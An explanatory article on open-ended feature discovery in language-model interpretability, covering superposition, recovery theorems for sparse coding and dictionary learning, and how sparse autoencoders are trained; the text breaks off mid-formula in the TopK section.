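# Open-ended feature discovery: listing the features encoded in an activation vector

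## What it means to list the features of an activation

Open-ended feature discovery is a part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A researcher takes a language model's internal state at one point in a text and tries to list everything that state encodes, without deciding beforehand what to look for. The state is a long row of numbers. Developers design the training procedure but don't assign meanings to the numbers, so researchers have to work out the meanings by studying the trained model.

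### Where the numbers come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which look up a vector for each token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position, and researchers call this updated vector the residual stream as it passes through the layers. An activation vector is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one position, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer at the word "bank".

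*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in text generators of this kind, the vector at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position. In "she sat on the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" can't reflect "river".

The MLP has its own activations. It projects the residual stream into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). The coordinates of the larger space are the neurons.

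A single coordinate is more likely to be meaningful in a vector of neuron activations than in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If one multiplies a vector like the residual stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and multiplies the weights that read it by $M^{-1}$, the model behaves exactly as before, but the coordinates have changed. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself. In a vector of neuron activations, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes properties of the text more likely to line up with single neurons. Even so, they often don't line up, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

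### Probes need a list

The older way to find out what a vector encodes is to ask about one concept at a time. A probe is a small classifier, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that it is often just logistic regression. To test for nouns, a researcher collects activation vectors $x$, labels each one "noun" or "not noun", and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

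$$p(\text{noun}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for nouns and near 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier does well on vectors outside its training set, the activations carry the information.

Training a probe takes little compute, but a probe can only find a concept that someone thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative, which is to break the network into components first and then work out what each one does. It gives the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic (where the count wraps around, as on a clock) by using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have trained a probe for it in advance.

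Safety research is another reason to list features. Elhage and colleagues want to be able to "enumerate over all features", because only a full enumeration would support a claim such as "none of the features related to deception takes part in this computation". Even a thousand successful probes would not support that claim, because they could miss a concept that matters.

### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

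Discovery needs some assumption about the form that features take inside the vector. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction and that an activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i f_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ not captured by the sum. Researchers usually also assume sparsity, which means that nearly all the $a_i$ are zero for any one vector. For example, a sentence about a sports injury is rarely also about video compression. Listing the features of $x$ then means finding the directions and reporting the few with nonzero $a_i$.

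Only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the network may still store the answer along one direction. The best-known evidence for linear storage comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The architecture is another reason to expect it, because a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input and can therefore pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

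Grindrod gives the example of the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick* ("Whenever I find myself growing grim…"). In a one-layer transformer, four directions had noticeable strength. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one apparently to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. Grindrod chose this word because the result was clean. Most words produce longer lists, and some of the entries are hard to interpret.

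A vector with $d$ coordinates has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, which would seem to cap the number of features at $d$. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show how a network can exceed the cap. In the simplest case the researchers invented five features. Each has a strength $a_i$ that is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five strengths into two numbers and then get them back:

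$$x = Wa, \qquad a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss is the squared error in each recovered strength, weighted more heavily for features the researchers marked as important. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At $S = 0.8$ it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At $S = 0.9$ it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, never uses superposition.

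With the pentagon's five arrows at length 1 and neighbours 72 degrees apart, a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two arrows. If $b$ is −0.31, the ReLU removes all the false readings and leaves the true one, somewhat reduced, which longer arrows would correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same vector, so the two cases can't be distinguished from its two numbers. The network still works because two features rarely occur together when each is absent nine times out of ten.

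Features crowd each other much less in a space with many dimensions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. This doesn't establish that large language models store features this way, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from networks as small as theirs.

### Why "every feature" needs a limit

Suppose the formula holds. If "encodes" just means that the information is there to extract, a complete list of features would be hopelessly long, because almost certainly *all* the information is there.

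Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer gives different prompts different final vectors at the last token. The result holds with probability one over the random starting weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps. In outline, the proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (very smooth), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore avoids the set of weights where the vectors coincide, with probability one, and gradient descent can't compress a region of positive volume into that set.

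The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, but someone would have to build them on purpose. A more practical concern is that the proof assumes real numbers, while computers store numbers with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat. But when Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, they found no two the same at any layer of any model they tried, counting vectors as the same if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also found no matches when they rounded the weights more coarsely.

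Each position is the last token of the text up to that point, so a single vector identifies that entire text. Every property of the text is therefore a function of the vector, including its topic, its tone, whether its number of letters is prime, and whether its fourth word rhymes with its ninth. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could compute any of these, though it might be very hard to build. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's vectors without an error, but it needs the vectors at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

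Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. The same result also makes a probe's success weaker evidence that the model itself has worked out what the probe extracts, because a powerful enough decoder may be able to extract anything.

### What should count

So a feature has to be more than an arbitrary function of the input, and Elhage and colleagues reject that definition for a similar reason. "Cat" and "car" look like features, they write, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to check on the network one is studying. Most work relies on some mix of three requirements that are easier to test.

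One requirement is that the property be linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to detect it. This probably rules out the prime letter counts, and it fits the way layers read their input.

Another definition says that a feature is something people can understand. A list of features is of little use if people can't understand its entries, but the definition is doubtful. Elhage and colleagues point out that a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure that no chemist recognises at first. Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description.

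Then there is use: the model's later computation should depend on the property. Testing this requires changing the activation and watching the output. With a direction $f$ of length 1, the two standard interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } x - (x \cdot f)\,f \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x + c f$$

Ablation removes whatever the vector contains along $f$, and steering adds a chosen amount $c$ along $f$. Grindrod recounts the most famous case of steering, in which researchers pushed Anthropic's model Claude along a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge until it talked about nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod also says that the push has to go well beyond the strengths that normally occur. Steering therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about what they do with it at normal strengths.

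A property can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces a dispute over whether language models represent truth. In 2023 two groups trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones by their activations, and one group described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state which carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether the outputs changed accordingly. The property could be read and understood from the start, but testing whether the model used it required separate experiments.

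A probe can detect a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and every later weight on that coordinate is zero. A probe for French would be 100 percent accurate, but ablating the direction would not change the network's output. The opposite happened with modular addition, where a network relied on a Fourier strategy that no one yet understood.

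Researchers often use "feature" more loosely than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, to directions and to nodes in a circuit, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues add that it sometimes means the part of the network that represents something (what philosophers call the *vehicle*) and sometimes what that part represents (the *content*). It seems best to reserve "feature" for the content, meaning a property that the model itself represents, which includes using the information. Under this definition, it helps if a feature is understandable, but it doesn't have to be. The claim that a feature lies along a single direction is a hypothesis rather than part of the definition.

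A discovery method typically trains a dictionary, a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activation vectors, often using a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and it is only a candidate for a feature. Grindrod illustrates the difference with an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many strips will be interchangeable and you can combine them to rebuild many words, but you learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean. Similarly, good reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the latents are the model's own features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also stresses that sparse autoencoders can decompose activations in more than one way.

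Williams and colleagues think the search for one true decomposition may be misguided, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. This standard is looser, but it still excludes latents that play no part in the model's computation, because they will support neither.

A list of latents can therefore rebuild the vector and still omit features that are present or include ones that are not. In the pentagon, with features 1 and 3 present, the list "feature 2, strength 0.62" rebuilds the vector perfectly, but it misses both features and reports one that is absent.

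## When the features can be recovered at all

Someone decoding the pentagon can get the wrong list even though they know all five directions exactly. With a language model, researchers don't know the directions either. The first problem is *sparse coding*, where the dictionary of directions is given and the task is to find which few features are active in one vector $x$ and how strongly. The second is *dictionary learning*, where only a collection of vectors is given and the task is to find the directions as well. Mathematicians studied both long before anyone applied them to language models, and their theorems give conditions under which only one answer exists.

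### Finding the active features

Take $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, and ignore the leftover term $\varepsilon$ for now. If two different lists of at most $k$ features add up to the same $x$, no method can tell which of them the model had. Whether this can happen depends on how much the directions overlap. The *mutual coherence* of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions:

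$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |f_i \cdot f_j|$$

The list behind $x$ is unique whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate this classical theorem with a short proof. Suppose two different lists give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2k$ nonzero strengths, and the features weighted by these strengths sum to zero. Let $s_j$ be the strength largest in magnitude. The other features must cancel it along $f_j$, but there are at most $2k-1$ of them and each contributes at most $\mu|s_j|$. Cancellation therefore requires $(2k-1)\mu \geq 1$, which the condition on $k$ rules out.

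In the pentagon, the largest overlap is 0.81, so the guarantee holds for $k < 1.12$. One active feature can always be identified, but two might not be, as features 1 and 3 showed.

An example closer to the size of a language model has 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, but $\mu$ is the largest overlap among 2.1 billion pairs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the standard bound that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives a value near 1 when $\mu$ is about 0.1. The guarantee is then $k < 5.5$, so it covers at most five active features. Directions chosen to reduce the largest overlap would raise this limit, but the Welch bound, a lower bound on $\mu$ for any dictionary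 of this size, is 0.015, so the guarantee could never cover more than 33.

Five is very few, and in practice recovery works far beyond it. Finding the shortest list that rebuilds $x$ is computationally intractable in general, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The usual substitute is L1 minimisation, which looks at all the lists that rebuild $x$ and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the standard condition for accurate recovery:

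$$d \geq C\,k \log(n/k)$$

The constant $C$ depends on the recovery guarantee required. For random directions and a typical set of active features, it is about 2 when the dictionary is large. With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 directions, roughly 400 active features can then be recovered.

The gap between 5 and 400 comes from what each calculation allows for. The coherence proof prepares for the case where every other active feature overlaps $f_j$ by the full 0.1 and they all push the same way. With random directions, most overlaps are around 0.016 and their signs vary, so they largely cancel. The combined interference from 400 features of strength 1 is typically about $\sqrt{400}/64$, or 0.3, where the coherence bound allows for 40. The average-case figure also tolerates rare failures, while the coherence guarantee covers every possible list. (There are guarantees for every list that also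 grow like $k\log(n/k)$, but with a larger $C$.)

For language models, the real number is probably between 5 and 400. The average-case calculation assumes the active features are drawn at random from the dictionary. But a text about poodles probably activates features for poodles, dogs and pets together, and these may well have similar directions. The lists that occur in practice could therefore be among those that are hard to recover.

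Overlap does the most damage when two directions are exactly opposite. If $f_2 = -f_1$, then

$$a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 = (a_1 - a_2) f_1$$

If two features point in opposite directions, strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same vector as feature 1 alone at 0.5. If the strengths are equal, the features sum to zero and no decoding algorithm can find them. A later layer that takes weighted sums of the vector can't find them either. One could therefore argue that the model has lost them at that point, and that a list of the features it uses should leave them out. Opposite pairs worked in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues because both members of a pair were present in only 4 percent of inputs.

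Trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions too, because most sparse autoencoders allow only positive strengths. Nelson and colleagues allow negative strengths, so that one direction can replace a pair. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keep strengths positive, arguing that the opposite of a feature would often be a different or even contradictory concept. Both choices can rebuild the same vectors, so we can't decide between them mathematically.

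### What the next layer can read

L1 minimisation is an elaborate search, but a layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums. Garg and colleagues therefore separate linear representation, which is the formula $x = \sum a_i f_i$, from *linear accessibility*, which means that a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates gives each strength back, to within some error $\epsilon$. Reading feature $i$ with a probe vector $b_i$ gives

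$$b_i \cdot x = a_i\,(b_i \cdot f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(b_i \cdot f_j)$$

and the second term is interference from the other active features. If the probe is $f_i$ itself and no strength exceeds 1, the interference stays below $k\mu$, so an overlap of $\epsilon/k$ is small enough. Random directions achieve this with $d$ on the order of $k^2 \log n$ for a fixed error. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because linear reading always needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ dimensions. An unrestricted decoder needs only $k\log(n/k)$. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear probe makes little difference.

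In the running example, an error of 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one, and with $\mu$ at 0.1 this again allows five active features. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 would allow about 4 billion features at the same $k$, but doubling $k$ to 10 would take about four times as many dimensions. The number of features active at once is therefore a much tighter limit than the total number of features.

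These are also worst-case figures. With 50 typical features active at strength 1, the false reading on an absent feature is usually around $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 0.11. In roughly one vector out of five, at least one absent feature would give a reading above 0.5. This suggests that a layer reading random directions linearly could handle tens of active features, but probably not hundreds.

Garg and colleagues also show that high coherence doesn't always prevent reading. They give every feature vector the same large extra component, so that all the features point in nearly the same direction, and then choose probes that are almost perpendicular to that component. The coherence guarantee is useless here, but each feature is still readable because its probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors. The construction needs long vectors, so it stops working if the features and probes must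 all have length close to 1.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the toy network's reconstruction error. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

### Finding the directions

Renumbering the directions in a dictionary doesn't change the activations it reconstructs, and neither does doubling a direction's length while halving its strengths. Dictionary learning therefore always leaves the order and scale of the directions ambiguous, and a "unique" dictionary is one that is unique up to order and scale.

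Sparsity makes anything more than this possible. Suppose that exactly two features are active in each vector. All the vectors with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all those with features 1 and 3 lie in another. In four or more dimensions, two planes through the origin usually meet only there, but these two meet along a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If one can sort the vectors into planes, one can find the feature directions from the lines where the planes meet. Hillar and Sommer prove a general version for $k$ active features by intersecting $k$-dimensional subspaces and working down one dimension at a time.

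Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved an earlier uniqueness theorem, which Hillar and Sommer summarise. It assumes that no two lists of $k$ features give the same vector, that each vector has exactly $k$ active features, and that every possible set of $k$ features occurs in at least $k+1$ vectors. It requires $k+1$ because any $k$ vectors lie in some $k$-dimensional subspace, whether or not they share the same active features. The theorem also assumes that $k+1$ vectors lie in such a subspace only if they do share the same active features, and it places similar conditions on any alternative dictionary.

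Hillar and Sommer remove the conditions on the rival. If the true dictionary satisfies the first assumption and there are enough suitable samples, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly from at most $k$ directions per vector must be the true one. When the strengths are random, it is enough to have

$$(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$$

vectors, with $k+1$ for each set of features. For 65,536 features this is about 6.4 billion vectors if two are active at a time, and about $6 \times 10^{22}$ if five are. Sparse autoencoders train on billions of tokens at most, according to Nelson and colleagues. The count is sufficient rather than necessary, though, and Hillar and Sommer point to experiments that succeeded with less data than their estimates.

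A uniqueness theorem doesn't show how to find the dictionary, and training can get stuck in a poor solution. Chen and colleagues note that a 2012 algorithm by Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright accurately recovers both the dictionary and the strengths in polynomial time if the strengths are sparse. The algorithm requires the directions to be linearly independent, so there can be at most $d$ of them, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that features switch on independently and that at most about $\sqrt{d}$ of them (64 in the running example) are active at once.

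Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra later handled dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, provided that the coherence is low. When overlaps between directions are small, a large dot product between two vectors suggests that they share a feature, and the feature's direction can be recovered from a cluster of vectors that share it. The number of active features has to stay below roughly $1/\mu$, reduced further by a logarithmic factor, and the features have to be close to independent. Under their assumptions, both algorithms need a number of samples that grows only polynomially, because the samples don't have to include every combination of features.

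### Where language-model activations break the assumptions

These theorems all assume that $x = \sum a_i f_i$. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason to believe this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They argue that networks trained for classification recover the variables behind their data up to a linear transformation, if the map from those variables to the activations is invertible. In their example, adding an image model's vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture of both. Even if this carries over to language models, the uniqueness theorems above require exact reconstruction, and the leftover term $\varepsilon$ is rarely zero in practice.

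Independence is harder to defend. Most sets of features will never occur together in any text, while others nearly always do. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that if two features always occur together, nothing in the data can separate them. Categories cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose that "dog" is active whenever "poodle" is. Then for any number $\lambda$,

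$$a_{\text{dog}} f_{\text{dog}} + a_{\text{poodle}} f_{\text{poodle}} = (a_{\text{dog}} + \lambda a_{\text{poodle}})\, f_{\text{dog}} + a_{\text{poodle}}\,(f_{\text{poodle}} - \lambda f_{\text{dog}})$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for "poodle" but reconstructs every vector equally well. When $\lambda$ is positive, the two latents are active on the same texts as before, so only the direction is uncertain. When $\lambda$ is negative, the strength of "dog" can fall to zero on poodle texts. A method that rewards sparsity may then select the shorter list, even though it omits "dog".

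Low coherence is also doubtful. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is likely unavoidable in language models, because their features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated. Miller and colleagues try to remove it by changing the model. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with a penalty on overlaps, then froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the model around it. The penalty reduced overlap and left the model's performance on grade-school mathematics problems about the same. Barez and colleagues say this approach makes the features unique and reliably recoverable. That seems too strong, because the penalty lowers the sum of squared overlaps, but the coherence guarantee depends on the largest overlap. The features also belong to the fine-tuned model and may differ from those of the original.

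### Proofs about sparse autoencoders

Researchers today do not use the older algorithms on language models. Chen and colleagues claim to have the first training algorithm for sparse autoencoders with a proof that it recovers the features. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias, which sets how easily the latent activates, so that it activates rarely but still sometimes. It provably recovers all the true features if the activation vectors are sparse, non-negative combinations drawn from the researchers' statistical model. They used an improved variant in their experiments on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It is not known whether real activations resemble the statistical model.

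*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that an autoencoder can't fully disentangle even independent features if they aren't sparse enough. Some features come out too weak or vanish.

Nelson and colleagues show that learning the same dictionary every time is not enough. They construct a dictionary for which two encoders can rebuild the data equally accurately and still disagree about which latents are active. Their remedy is a condition on the dictionary $D$, whose columns are the directions:

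$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|Dz\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

Here $z$ is a list of strengths. When $\delta$ is small, the condition rules out cancellation, so a list with large strengths can't produce a tiny vector. The classical version must hold for every sparse $z$, which can't be checked in practice. Nelson and colleagues require it only for latents that appear in at least one of two lists that actually occur, which is easy to measure on a trained autoencoder.

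The lists must also vary enough that, for each latent, some pairs of lists share that latent and no other. "Poodle" fails this test if "dog" is also a latent, because any two lists that share "poodle" also share "dog". When the conditions hold, separate training runs give nearly the same lists, but those runs could agree with each other and still miss the model's features. Nelson and colleagues treat this repeatability as a prerequisite for finding the true features.

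In practice nobody knows how many features there are, so the dictionary is probably the wrong size. Peng and colleagues consider this problem by supposing that a true dictionary describes every vector with at most $k$ features, and that all sets of $k$ features occur with enough variety in their strengths. Then no well-behaved dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than $k$ latents each, and a dictionary with fewer latents in total than the true one must sometimes use at least $2k$. They compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Using "tree" and "sidewalk" instead still takes only two words, and a lone tree can be described with one of them.

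Their second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers that feature when

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. A small dictionary should therefore find the most common features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak in numbers. If prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, 65,536 latents are sure to recover only a few hundred features, give or take a constant factor, although far more were recoverable in simulations. The theorem also assumes that no feature always accompanies another. For parent and child features like "dog" and "poodle", Peng and colleagues prove a version that recovers when each feature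 is active but not its exact direction.

They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. This fits the theory, but shared directions could also reflect the data or the training method. The result also may not apply to activations inside a text generator. Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries also contain mixtures of features, which larger ones separate. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responds to both mathematical transformations and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary has a separate latent for each.

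## How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and identifies which are active in a given vector. It converts an activation vector into a long list of direction strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Autoencoders are classically used for compression, as *Position* (2025) explains, with a middle layer much smaller than the input. An SAE's middle layer is usually larger than its input, but only a few of its units can be active at once.

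A standard SAE trains on activations from one place in one model, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer. The language model's weights normally stay fixed while the SAE trains.

### One training run

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an early, detailed recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages of text, saved the neuron activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many texts.

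Training repeats the same few operations on one batch of 8,192 vectors after another. First, the encoder computes the strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

The matrix $E$ has one row for each latent, so each latent takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, adds its own constant from $b$, and applies the ReLU. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues read its five features in almost the same way. The vector $c$ starts near the middle of the data and changes during training.

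The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The columns of $D$ are the learned directions. The loss, averaged over the batch, is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for smaller total strength. Without the penalty, an SAE could use two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. It would then copy every vector exactly but would not discover any features.

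Finally, the optimiser calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Bricken and colleagues made a million of these updates on just over 8 billion vectors, using each vector only once. They found that more training data made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret.

L1 minimisation searches for the best list of features separately for each vector, while the encoder produces its list in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but chose the weaker encoder, partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm could recover features that the model can't access, since the model's layers are about as simple as the encoder. This is a good reason to distrust a very powerful encoder, but it doesn't show that the model uses the features a simple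 one finds.

Bricken and colleagues let the direction that detects each latent differ from the direction the decoder writes, so $E$ need not be the transpose of $D$. When latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder rows pointed further apart, which reduced false readings on one latent caused by another. Garg and colleagues' probes rely on the same idea. A replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column.

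The two matrices account for nearly all of an SAE's size. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 coordinates, so a dictionary 32 times as wide has 73,728 latents. Each matrix has $2{,}304 \times 73{,}728$ entries, or about 170 million, so the SAE needs about 340 million weights. The constants in $b$ and $c$ add only 76,032. SAEs of this size for all 26 of the model's layers would have 8.8 billion weights in total, more than three times as many as the model itself.

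### Why the directions need a fixed length

Lengthening the directions in a dictionary and shrinking the strengths to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training could bring the L1 penalty close to zero this way without making the lists any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by keeping every column of $D$ at length 1.

At first they reset the lengths after every update. This interfered with the optimiser, whose running averages of past gradients included changes in length that the reset had undone. They got slightly better results by removing the part of each gradient that points along the column before making the update. Another solution is to drop the constraint and multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

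### How the L1 penalty shrinks strengths

The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the directions are exactly right. Suppose $x - c$ lies along one learned direction with strength $a$. The loss is then

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

and its minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature at strength 1 gets a reading of 0.9, one at 0.15 gets 0.05, and one at 0.08 disappears from the list. This is called shrinkage, and statisticians have known about it since Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on regression with an L1 penalty.

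Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They ran the encoder, kept its choice of active latents, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were larger on average than the encoder's. Using them improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty. The penalty therefore also seems to lead to worse directions or worse choices of latents, which adjusting the strengths afterwards can't fix.

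### Dead latents

Some latents permanently stop activating during training. If a latent's output is zero on every vector, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so the optimiser has no gradient with which to update them. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died.

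Bricken and colleagues revive dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they look for latents that have not activated in the last 12,500 updates, which is about 100 million vectors. They measure the reconstruction loss on 819,200 vectors and draw one vector for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the vector's loss, which favors vectors that the dictionary reconstructs badly. The latent takes on the direction of its vector. Its encoder row gets the same direction but only a fifth of the usual length, so that the latent activates weakly at first and doesn't disrupt the others. Resampling still causes sudden jumps in the loss, and training can diverge if it is done too often.

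Gao and colleagues use an additional loss instead, which they call AuxK. After the normal reconstruction, the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Training then minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically set to 1/32. The dead latents receive gradients again, and the extra computation adds only about 10 percent to the cost. The team also started training with $E$ equal to the transpose of $D$, which helped too. With both measures, 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

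Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that activated on roughly one token in ten million, and could interpret almost none of them. They think the group is an artefact of SAE training, so the number of latents that activate can be much larger than the number of candidate features.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Most later designs keep the decoder and change how the encoder decides which latents are active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to remove shrinkage. They give each latent two scores, a gate $g_i$ and a magnitude $r_i$, and set

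$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(r_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it discourages latents from activating without pulling down their strengths. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, these gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

TopK removes the penalty altogether. Let $h_i$ be the score of latent $i$ before any cutoff, and let $h_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest score for the vector. Then

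$$z_i = h_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i \geq h_{(k)}]$$

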